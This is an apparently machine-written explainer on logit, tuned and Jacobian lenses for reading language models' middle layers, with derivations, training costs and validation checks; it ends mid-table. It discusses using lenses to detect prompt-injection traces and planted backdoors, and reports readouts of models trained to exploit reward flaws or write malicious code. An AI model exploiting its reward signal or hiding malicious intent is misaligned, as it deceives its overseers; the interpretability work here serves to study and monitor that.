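# Reading safety-relevant internal states of language models with the logit lens and the tuned lens

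## What a lens readout measures

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. After the last layer, it converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to select the next token. A lens applies this final conversion to the numbers at a middle layer, which approximates the probabilities the model would have produced had it stopped there. The simplest version, the logit lens, dates from 2020 and requires no training.

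Lenses matter for safety because a model's output shows only the result of its computation, and some failures may be easier to recognize in the intermediate layers. Researchers have used lenses to study whether a model given misleading examples favors the correct answer in its middle layers and then switches to the false one, and whether a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model processes) leaves a recognizable trace across the layers. They have also studied at which layer and token a refusal forms, and whether the answer is already readable before a model starts writing out its reasoning.

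### From token to prediction

A lens works on tokens, which don't line up neatly with words. "Colosseum", an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and may take a different number in another model. Each token starts as a vector that encodes little more than which token it is. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google that recurs in this literature, the vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers.

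A layer never replaces the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as a simple update, which looks as follows if h₀ is the starting vector and hₗ is the vector after layer ℓ:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here Fₗ is everything that layer ℓ contributes. It combines the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, with the output of a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Unrolling the equation shows that the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is called a hidden state.

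To make a prediction, the model first normalizes the last hidden state. LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one column per vocabulary item, to give each item a score called a logit. Finally, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

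Suppose now that the run has only reached layer ℓ. The logits that the model will eventually produce are

LayerNorm(hₗ + the sum of all later layer outputs) W_U

and the logit lens sets the later outputs to zero:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W_U

nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, observing that the distributions it produces from successive layers of GPT-2 converge more or less steadily on the model's final prediction. The method can work because every layer adds to the same vector, so a contribution toward some word at layer 10 is still there at layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it. However, it is not guaranteed to work, and on some models it yields mostly noise, so later researchers trained replacements for it.

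The additive structure also lets one measure a single layer's contribution to the logits. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, describes direct logit attribution, which multiplies only that layer's output by W_U. This shows which layer added an answer to the running total, whereas the logit lens shows where the answer becomes visible in that total. The contributions sum exactly to the logits only if one holds the normalization's scale fixed, because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

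Papers differ in which vector they assign to a layer number, so "layer 14" in one can be "layer 15" in another, and a comparison between papers needs to settle this first. In Belrose and colleagues' printed equation, hₗ is the vector that enters layer ℓ. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as the sum of everything up to layer ℓ. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes two readings inside each layer, one before attention and one before the small network.

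### How a lens differs from a probe

The older way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe, a classifier that learns to detect one concept in hidden states from labeled examples. Each new concept requires new labels and a new probe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

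A lens needs no labels. The logit lens has nothing to fit, and trained lenses use the model's own final distribution as their target (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*). One lens can therefore be used for many analyses, including ones not planned when it was fitted. Belrose and colleagues also stress that a probe trained on ground-truth labels can learn to compute something the model did not, in which case its accuracy partly reflects the probe. Training a lens only to match the model's output does not reward such extra computation.

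A lens can show only what the vocabulary can express. If a hidden state encodes the length of a sentence in a direction that doesn't favor any particular word, a probe can find it but a lens will show nothing useful. Ideas that take several tokens to write are also a problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) list this among the main limits of their own lens, which in its basic form covers only single-token concepts. So the absence of a word from a readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. I think *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) is right, for this purpose, to ask only whether the hidden state is already aligned with the model's own output space.

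To find out whether later layers use the information a lens reads, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state, because the readout alone doesn't show this.

### Trajectory, margin and depth

Applying a lens at one token after every layer gives a sequence of distributions called the prediction trajectory. The full trajectory is unwieldy. For a model with 34 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, it contains 1.7 million probabilities, nearly all for words irrelevant to the question. When the task has a fixed set of answers, one can keep only the probabilities of those answers at each layer. Belrose and colleagues do this for multiple-choice tasks by recording the log-probability of each option, or the difference between the two log-probabilities when there are only two options.

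That difference is the margin: the log-probability of one answer minus the log-probability of its rival, at a given layer. It has a convenient property. The softmax divides every word's score by the same total, so the total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, and the margin equals the difference between the two logits. The rest of the vocabulary drops out. If m is the margin (in natural logarithms), the probability of the first answer, counting only the two, is

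1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A logit margin of 0 between two answers is a tie, and a margin of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 0.73 of their combined probability. The margin can mislead because it doesn't depend on how large that combined probability is. At an early layer, the two answers together may hold a thousandth of the total probability while the lens puts nearly all the rest on punctuation, and the margin can still be large. Reports of a margin should therefore include the answers' combined probability.

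Prediction depth reduces the trajectory further to a single number, the layer from which the lens's top answer no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on image classifiers, which used it to measure how difficult an example is. They tested it on Pythia 12B, an open model with saved copies from 143 points in its training, by comparing each question's prediction depth with the training step at which the model's answer became stable. With their tuned lens, which adds a trained correction to each layer, the two correlated positively on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on 8 of the 11 and negative on two. Prediction depth therefore seems to track something about difficulty, but it depends on both the model and the lens, so depths from different lenses aren't interchangeable.

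### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A model with six layers answers a question that has one correct and one false option, and a lens at the last token of the prompt gives these margins for the correct answer over the false one:

| Layer | Margin | Probability of the correct answer, counting only the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
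| 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The correct answer leads through layer 4, with its best reading at layer 3. The false answer leads from layer 5 onward, so the prediction depth is 5.

An observer who sees only the output has only the last row of the table, in which the model gives the false answer with a probability of 0.82. A second model whose margin fell evenly from −0.2 to −1.5 would look the same to that observer, but it would call for a different response, because it may simply lack the fact. In the first model, something between layers 3 and 6 moved the prediction away from the correct answer. The margin falls by 1.2 at layer 4, 1.2 at layer 5 and 0.7 at layer 6, which suggests where to look. Halawi and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real models given false examples, but they measured accuracy over many questions, whereas the invented table covers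 only one.

The single numbers omit some of this. A depth of 5 doesn't indicate whether the early leader was the correct answer, because a trajectory that started out false and turned correct at layer 5 would have the same depth. A margin of 1.6 at layer 3 means that the hidden state favored one word over another under this lens, but not that the model "knew" the answer in any strong sense.

Turning such readings into a detector requires a score and a way to grade it. One possible score is the drop from the highest margin to the final one, which is 3.1 in the table. The usual grade is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three prompts with false examples have drops of 3.1, 2.0 and 0.6, and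 three with correct examples have drops of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case, the prompt with false examples, scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms would result if attacks were rare.

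### Which token, and which words

A model computes a prediction at every token of its input, so a lens can produce a readout for each token at each layer. For a question with a short answer, the natural place to read is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and Halawi and colleagues read there. But an intermediate step can appear at an earlier layer at another token. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looked for the unstated middle step, Texas. Over the 25 such questions about U.S. cities that the model answered correctly, the logit lens placed the state among its top five words from about layer 22 at the city token, but only from about layer 25 at the last token. Reading only the last token would therefore date the step about three layers late, and looking only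 for the final answer would miss it.

Readouts can also be compared across token positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) averages the probability of a correct intermediate value over layers and tracks it from one position to the next, to find out when in the sequence the value becomes readable. The more layers and positions a search covers, the more likely a plausible word is to turn up somewhere by chance. Fixing the position in advance avoids this. When a search is unavoidable, scoring a wrong answer of the same kind over the same layers and positions gives a baseline.

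The choice of words can matter down to a leading space. "D" and " D" are unrelated vocabulary items, each with its own column in the unembedding. In Llama 3.1 their token IDs are 35 and 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the effect of this difference on ordinary multiple-choice scoring, where the prompt ends in "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters. Across 15 models, attaching the space to the letter instead of to the prompt raised accuracy, at most by just over 11 percentage points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on the HellaSwag test. Most changes on the main benchmark were far smaller (Llama 3.1 8B went from 61.5% to 63.9%), but they were enough to change which model came first. Options labeled with numbers showed no difference, because the tokenizer splits the space from the digit either way.

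These figures concern final outputs, but a lens applies the same columns of the unembedding at every layer, so a poor choice of word can distort the whole trajectory. Capitalization and leading spaces raise the same problem, because "Yes", "yes" and " yes" are typically separate tokens. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all reasonable spellings of each answer before taking the margin, which can reverse a reading. If " yes" has probability 0.20, "Yes" has 0.15, " no" has 0.25 and the other spellings have zero, then the margin of " yes" over " no" is −0.22, while the margin of both affirmative forms over " no" is 0.34. The list of spellings has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results, and it should cover both answers equally thoroughly.

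Answers that span several tokens are harder to read with a lens. At the last token of the prompt, a lens shows only the answer's first token, which may also begin many other words. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for 13 philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several middle layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Interpreting "co" requires guessing how the word continues. The lens can't distinguish two answers that share a first token at this position. Reading the second token requires feeding the first back into the model, so the prompt then contains part of the answer.

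Zahedi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping only questions whose answer words are single tokens, which gives clean readings on a narrower set of questions. Any choice of words can be checked without extra work at the last layer, where the logit lens is identical to the model's output. If the chosen words hold little of the probability there, they are the wrong words for that prompt.

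## Choosing and fitting a lens

On some models, the logit lens's readings at middle layers are nearly useless. The tuned lens fixes much of this, but its training pulls every reading toward the model's final answer, which makes it harder to detect when the middle layers disagree with that answer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures how small changes at a layer affect the model's final layer and uses those measurements to decode the hidden state. Unlike the tuned lens, it doesn't learn to predict the output.

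### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, a later family of open models. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to fix this by passing the hidden state through the model's last layer before the normalization and unembedding, but this helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

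The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models. In more than half of their layers, its top prediction is often the token the model has just read rather than a plausible next token. It is easy to mistake this repeated token for an early answer if it is also one of the candidate answers.

The lens's probabilities can be biased even where its top words look sensible. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over many tokens of text and did the same for the model's final distribution. An unbiased lens would give each word the same average probability as the model does, even if individual predictions differed. Their measure of bias is the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they match. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia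 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, is only 0.0068 bits.

Bias of this size can make a model seem to switch answers when it didn't. If a lens favors "yes" over "no" at layers 10 to 20 regardless of the question, the model will seem to have started with "yes" on every question it answers "no". Belrose and colleagues make the same point in terms of betting. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict, so one can't interpret a trajectory with a known bias as beliefs responding to new evidence.

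The other source of error is drift, a change between layers in the direction that represents a concept. The logit lens assumes that a concept lies along the same direction at layer 10 as at the output, but the architecture does not require this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found drift in Pythia 12B when they compared the covariance of hidden-state entries at different layers. The covariances differed more between layers that were farther apart, often with a sharp change at the final layer. Two entries with very large variance also appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them. A lens that depends on such outliers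 can fail at layers that lack them.

The logit lens may still work on a newer model. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared lenses for detecting prompt injections on GPT-2 and Llama 3, and they suspect that the tuned lens's large advantage in the original study of that task was specific to Pythia. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes/no questions and found no sign that the choice affected its results much, although this check used one training seed and only some of the layers. The failures depend on the model, so the lens needs to be tested on the model being studied.

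### Deriving and training the tuned lens

The tuned lens keeps the model's own normalization and unembedding and changes only what goes into them. Its derivation starts from the zero that the logit lens substitutes for the later layers' output, which is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add about 5 to some entry of the vector on nearly every token, a decoder that assumes 0 is off by 5 each time, while one that assumes 5 is nearly right. Belrose and colleagues therefore give each layer a learned constant vector bₗ:

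LogitLens(hₗ + bₗ)

The constant corrects the average offset but not the drift. For the drift they multiply the hidden state by a learned square matrix Aₗ, which can rotate, stretch and mix its entries until the directions in use at layer ℓ line up with those that the unembedding expects:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The pair (Aₗ, bₗ) is the translator for layer l. Training starts with Aₗ as the identity matrix and bₗ as zero, which gives the logit lens.

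At each token, training compares the lens's distribution q with the model's final distribution p and adjusts the translator to reduce the KL divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over every vocabulary item v. As an invented example, suppose that the model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the lens gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.085. That is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and equals 0.12 bits. The model's probabilities weight the terms, so the lens loses most by underrating a word that the model favors. The model itself stays frozen throughout.

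Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on text from the validation set of the model's original training data when it was available, and held out a separate part for evaluation. They ran 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, using 262,144 tokens per step, or about 65.5 million in total. The learning rate started at 1.0 and fell linearly. They used a weight decay of 0.001 and clipped gradients to a norm of 1. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

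The tuned lens learns a translator for each layer instead of a new unembedding. A translator has as many rows and columns as the hidden state has entries, while an unembedding has one column for each of 50,000 to 250,000 vocabulary items. Belrose and colleagues found that learning the larger matrices took considerably more training and often resulted in worse predictions.

On held-out text, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens for every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters, and had much less bias. However, it applies one fixed affine map per layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), while the layers it approximates are nonlinear. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that the tuned lens can therefore miss an attention head's contribution, just as the logit lens does, when the head's output becomes the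 answer only after a later network transforms it.

Many safety measurements concern a chat model for which only the base model has a published lens. Belrose and colleagues tested whether that lens can be reused. They combined the translators from LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the reused lens increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference.

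This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models and ordinary chat training. The average over normal conversations could be good even if the borrowed lens were inaccurate on the rare prompts that trigger a deliberately trained, unusual behavior. Borrowing is attractive for audits because, with the same lens on both models, any difference between the readouts comes from the models. For measuring a single fine-tuned model, refitting is safer if resources allow.

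### Lowering the cost for large models

A translator for a hidden state of width d has d² + d parameters. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so each translator has about 67 million parameters, and 80 of them, one per layer, have 5.4 billion. Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted to read the model at 482 points, six inside each layer and two more at the ends of the model. Full translators for all of these points would have 32 billion parameters. Training them would take 388 GB of memory for the weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages, but the GPU holds only 40 GB.

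Their system OmniLens, from August 2026, restricts the form of the matrix instead. Each translator leaves the hidden state as it is and adds a correction that passes through a bottleneck of r numbers:

Aₗ = I + (α/r)BC

Here I is the identity matrix, C compresses the hidden state to r numbers, B expands them to full width, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, a translator for the 70B model has about 1.06 million parameters, a reduction of 98.4%. The optimizer memory for all 482 translators falls to 6.1 GB.

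On GPT-2 Small, where training full translators takes little enough compute to allow a comparison, the average KL divergence from the model's output was 0.600 nats for rank-64 translators and 0.543 for full ones. The two lenses gave the same top word for 88.8% of tokens at the final layer, but only 56.7% at layer 0. Training at rank 64 from the start works better than cutting a full translator down to rank 64 after training. The first method came within 7% of the full lens, while the second raised the final-layer divergence by 54%.

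The other large cost is the KL divergence itself, because every lens has to score the whole vocabulary at every token. OmniLens offers two ways to score only part of it. One keeps the k words to which the model gives the highest probability, rescales both distributions to sum to one over those words, and ignores the rest. This changes what the lens learns. The alternative computes the terms for the top words exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample of words, weighted so that the expected value equals the full divergence. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared them on GPT-2 Small with rank-64 translators:

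| Training objective | KL at final layer (nats) | KL, mean of 12 layers | KL, first four layers | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 | 16.3 GB |
| Top 256 words only | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 | 4.7 GB |
| Top 256 words plus 256 sampled | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 | 8.2 GB |

Keeping only the top words saves the most memory and does little harm at the last layer, but it nearly doubles the divergence at the early layers. With 512 words instead of 256, the lens's ranking of the leading words in the first four layers was slightly anticorrelated with a full tuned lens's ranking. A study that compares early and late layers, as most of the safety uses do, should therefore use the sampled version.

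Training the 482 lenses took about 360 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs, or the equivalent across several machines. There is no full-rank lens for the 70B model to compare them with, so the evidence that low-rank lenses are nearly as good comes from smaller models.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also used OmniLens to train 126 lenses for Llama-3.1-405B on 96 GPUs, but for only eight steps, compared with 250 for the 70B model. The training loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2. They call the run a "systems demonstration only" because it shows that the software can train lenses at this size, but not that the lenses are useful.

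### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ affects the final layer's vector. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit change in entry j of the hidden state. Multiplying the matrix by a sufficiently small change in the hidden state predicts how the final vector will change through the combined effect of all the layers in between.

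Through attention, a change at one token also affects later tokens, so there is a separate Jacobian for every pair of a source position t and a target position t′ at or after it. These matrices also differ from prompt to prompt. The Jacobian lens averages them into one matrix per layer:

Jₗ = average over prompts and positions t of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

where L is the final layer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains the purpose of the averaging, which is to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from whatever one context makes of it. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by the matrix and decodes the result as usual:

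JacobianLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Jₗhₗ)

The matrix can change which token scores highest. In an invented example, a hidden state has two entries, (2, 1), and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Dallas" and the second as the score for "Texas". Ignoring normalization, the logit lens scores "Dallas" at 2 and "Texas" at 1. If the later layers shrink the first entry to a fifth of its value and add 1.5 times its original value to the second, J has the rows (0.2, 0) and (1.5, 1). The Jacobian lens then scores "Dallas" at 0.4 and "Texas" at 4.

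Estimating the matrix takes unlabeled text and backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients in training), but doesn't change the model's weights. Each prompt requires one forward pass and one backward pass per entry of the final vector (2,560 for Gemma-3-4B-it), though software can batch the backward passes. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens. They also found that the reference code differs from the published description in ways that matter for reproduction. The description averages over the later positions t′, while the code sums over them and skips the first 16 positions of every prompt, where activations have unusual statistics.

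*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, is an example of careful fitting. The available lens for its Gemma model had been fitted on the base version, so the researchers fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version with 100 WikiText sequences. They also ran their code and the reference code on the same model, and the results agreed to within 10⁻⁸.

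The Jacobian lens should show what a hidden state makes available for the model to output, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which applies the lens to the recognition of dangerous requests, warns against treating its distribution as a prediction of the next token, and uses only the top 100 words at each layer. The Jacobian and logit lenses gave very different results on the two-step questions about state capitals from Zahedi and colleagues. At the city token, the state, which the question didn't name, entered the Jacobian lens's top five words at a median of layer 7. This was 15 layers earlier than with the logit lens. A state belonging to a different question never entered the top five under either lens. The model doesn't need to output "Texas" right after "Dallas", so a lens tuned to the next word is unlikely to show it, even if later tokens depend on it.

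An auditor may care about such content. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the readout of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal, and "secretly" and "trick" in the readout of a model disposed to write malicious code.

At a country's own token, the lens ranks the country first or second from layer 1 onward, but Zahedi and colleagues found that it ranks many ordinary words far lower at theirs. The words in their antonym and translation tasks averaged around 200th place at layer 4, and those with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. They attribute this to the averaging, which preserves the effects a word has consistently across contexts. A name usually has the same effect everywhere, while the effect of a word like "flat", which has 24 senses, depends on which meaning the context supports. Before searching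 for words such as "false" or "harm", one should therefore check that the lens can find them at tokens where they occur.

Early layers are also unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that the readout in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, which would be roughly layers 13 to 31 in a 34-layer model. *U-Space* (2026), which studies how models represent uncertainty, gives a similar range, from the end of the first third to just before the final layers. Where this range starts evidently depends on the word, given how early Zahedi and colleagues could read the names of states.

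In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that the early failures occur because a linear map can't reproduce the curvature of the layers it replaces, and more layers mean more curvature. They also prove that if hidden states were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix found by ordinary linear regression that best predicts the average of the current and future final-layer vectors. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, which adds a second error. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output.

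*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) draws a sharp distinction between the Jacobian lens, which comes from the model's own local behavior, and lenses that researchers fit to a decoding objective. Under Yan and colleagues' assumptions, the distinction is less sharp, because the Jacobian lens would also be the solution to a prediction problem, though with a different target from the tuned lens's. However, their derivation treats the future as a function of the one hidden state, while in a real model it also depends on the other tokens. The Jacobian holds those tokens fixed, but a regression can pick up what they contribute whenever the hidden state correlates with them.

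Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs connect a token to its own prediction or a nearby one. Others involve a few positions that influence many later tokens or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average number of layer-and-token cells that showed the right intermediate concept from 18.7 to 22.1. They could not cleanly separate the next-word part of the readout from the rest, and they describe the work as still in progress.

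Another refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians with weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the weights are fitted so that the lens shows the intermediate step on a set of example questions. Fitting therefore requires labeled tasks, and later success on similar questions is weaker evidence than it would be for the original lens.

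### When a tuned lens skips ahead

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output using any information in the hidden state. If the state holds both an intermediate step and clues to the eventual answer, the lens does better in training by showing the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step.

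For safety work, the worry is that a lens will hide a difference between the model's intermediate and final predictions. In an invented example, the hidden state at layer 15 contains support for the correct answer, c = 2, and a marker, s = 1, which is present whenever the examples in the prompt carry false labels. The later layers ignore the marker, but their attention retrieves the false label from the examples and lowers the correct answer's margin by 3, to −1. A lens that reads only c would give a margin of 2 at layer 15 and show the change when it happens. But because the marker always accompanies the later drop, a translator trained on enough such prompts would learn to compute c − 3s. It would give −1 at layer 15, so the trajectory would not show the switch.

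The Jacobian lens would give 2 here, because changing the marker has no effect on the output. If later layers did use the marker to reverse the answer, the lens would include that effect, averaged over the text used for fitting. It is therefore less prone to skipping ahead, but its output still reflects computation after layer 15.

How much a given tuned lens skips ahead has to be measured. Its training text contains few prompts with false examples, so it may never learn a marker for them. Belrose and colleagues looked for directions in Pythia 410M that strongly affect the tuned lens but barely affect the model, and found none at the layer they highlight. They also saw a middle-layer advantage under false examples in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, so skipping ahead doesn't always erase the disagreement.

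Training a tuned lens favors agreement with the output, so a disagreement at a middle layer is meaningful, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of agreement. With the logit lens, the main risk is that bias and drift can make a layer appear to disagree when it doesn't. For a study of switches, I would therefore run both and trust a disagreement most when it appears in both. I would add the Jacobian lens where the question concerns an intermediate idea that the model doesn't output next. If the aim is only to separate normal from unusual inputs, skipping matters less, because the detector needs the trajectories to differ but doesn't need them to be faithful at each layer.

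### Checks before use

The easiest check is to compare a lens's output after the last layer with the model's own distribution. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens must both reproduce that distribution, apart from rounding error. If they don't, the code probably applies the wrong normalization or reads the wrong vector. A tuned lens that leaves the last state unchanged should pass the same test.

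For the other layers, the main measure is the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's on held-out text. Researchers should report it for each layer, because an average can hide a poor reading at the layer where the claimed effect occurs. In the GPT-2 Small comparison, the divergence was 0.043 at the final layer but 1.019 in the first four layers. The measurement is also worth repeating on prompts like those in the study, since a lens that works on encyclopedia text may do worse on chat templates or long lists of examples.

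A high divergence may mean that the lens is misreading the layer or that the layer does not yet contain the information. Comparing several lenses at the same layer helps distinguish the two, because if one has a much lower divergence, the layer does contain the information.

Top-1 agreement, the share of tokens for which the lens's top word matches the model's final top word, is easier to interpret. Reports need to state what the lens is compared with. Pettyjohn and colleagues' 88.8%, for example, is the agreement between two lenses, which can agree while both differ from the model. For a multiple-choice study, agreement among the permitted answers is more relevant than agreement over the full vocabulary.

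Both measures reward skipping ahead, and neither can detect it. Testing for it requires questions with a known intermediate step, such as Zahedi and colleagues' questions about state capitals. On these, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital at the last token in 92% of cases, and the logit lens gave the same order. A tuned lens that shows the capital without first showing the state is poorly suited to timing a switch. These questions are also a better test of the Jacobian lens than KL divergence is, because that lens isn't meant to match the next-token distribution.

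Bias requires a separate test. The general test compares average distributions, as Belrose and colleagues did, but a study that relies on a margin can test that margin directly. The researcher collects neutral prompts for which the model's final margin averages zero, then computes the lens's average margin at each layer. If the average at layer 12 is 1.1 in favor of "yes", a reading of 0.9 in favor of "yes" on a test prompt is, if anything, evidence for "no".

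The Jacobian lens needs this test too. Its formula has no constant term, so it can't correct for an average offset from the later layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a related problem when they decoded the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights, looking for words that would reveal a planted backdoor. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens usually ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. But it also promoted the same unrelated words at many layers, so most of this advantage disappeared when they combined the layers.

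Finally, a trained lens depends on its random seed. The final-layer divergence of a full tuned lens on GPT-2 Small varied only from 0.039 to 0.049 across three seeds, but conclusions about particular layers can vary far more. Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses on Llama-3-8B to find the layer where spelling out a missing fact most increased the probability of the correct answer. Across three seeds, the full-rank lens gave layers 22, 24 and 31. The lens trained only on the top words gave the final layer twice and layer 10 once, while the one trained with the sampled objective always gave layer 18 or 19.

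A claim that something happens at a particular layer should therefore be based on at least three separately trained lenses and include the range of their results. The Jacobian lens has no training seed, but fitting it separately on each half of the text gives a similar check.

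## Catching a switch from a correct to a false answer

When the examples in a prompt carry false labels, a language model often copies the mistake. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers where this happens. The middle layers can be more accurate than the model's final output, an effect they call overthinking. This result is an average over many questions, so it isn't enough to catch the switch on a single prompt. In later studies, where a user's stated opinion overrides the model's answer, the correct answer had no clear lead in the middle layers to begin with.

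### The false-label experiment

The experiment uses few-shot prompts, which show the model labeled examples (demonstrations) followed by a new input to label. Every demonstration has its true label in one condition, while in the other the researchers shift the labels cyclically among the classes. For example, if the classes are animal, plant and sport, every animal might get the label "plant", every plant "sport" and every sport "animal". Each prompt uses the same shift throughout, but the shift and the examples vary between prompts.

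Halawi and colleagues ran this on 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topic, and on toy tasks of their own. They tested 11 open models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B and three instruction-tuned models. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT-2 XL, which has a shorter context window. They applied the logit lens at the last token after every layer.

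As expected, false labels made GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, less accurate. Compared with correct labels, its final accuracy with 40 demonstrations was 0.28 lower with false labels, 0.15 lower with random labels, and 0.12 lower when half the labels were correct.

A model could lose accuracy because the labels confuse it or because it imitates them. To tell these causes apart, the researchers used the nine datasets with more than two labels and counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the shift assigned to the input's class. This rate doubled by the fortieth demonstration, so GPT-J was imitating the labels.

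### Calibrated accuracy

All of these accuracies are calibrated to correct for a model's preference for one label word over another. On a paraphrase task, for example, GPT-J gave "True" a higher probability than "False" for inputs of both classes. Ordinary accuracy would then be close to chance even if the model gave "True" a higher probability when that was the right label than when it wasn't.

For two classes, calibrated accuracy counts an input as correct if its true label has a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. As an invented example, suppose that a lens gives the word "Positive" these probabilities for ten film reviews, with "Negative" taking the rest:

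| True class | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.72 |
| Negative | 0.78, 0.70, 0.66, 0.64, 0.61 |

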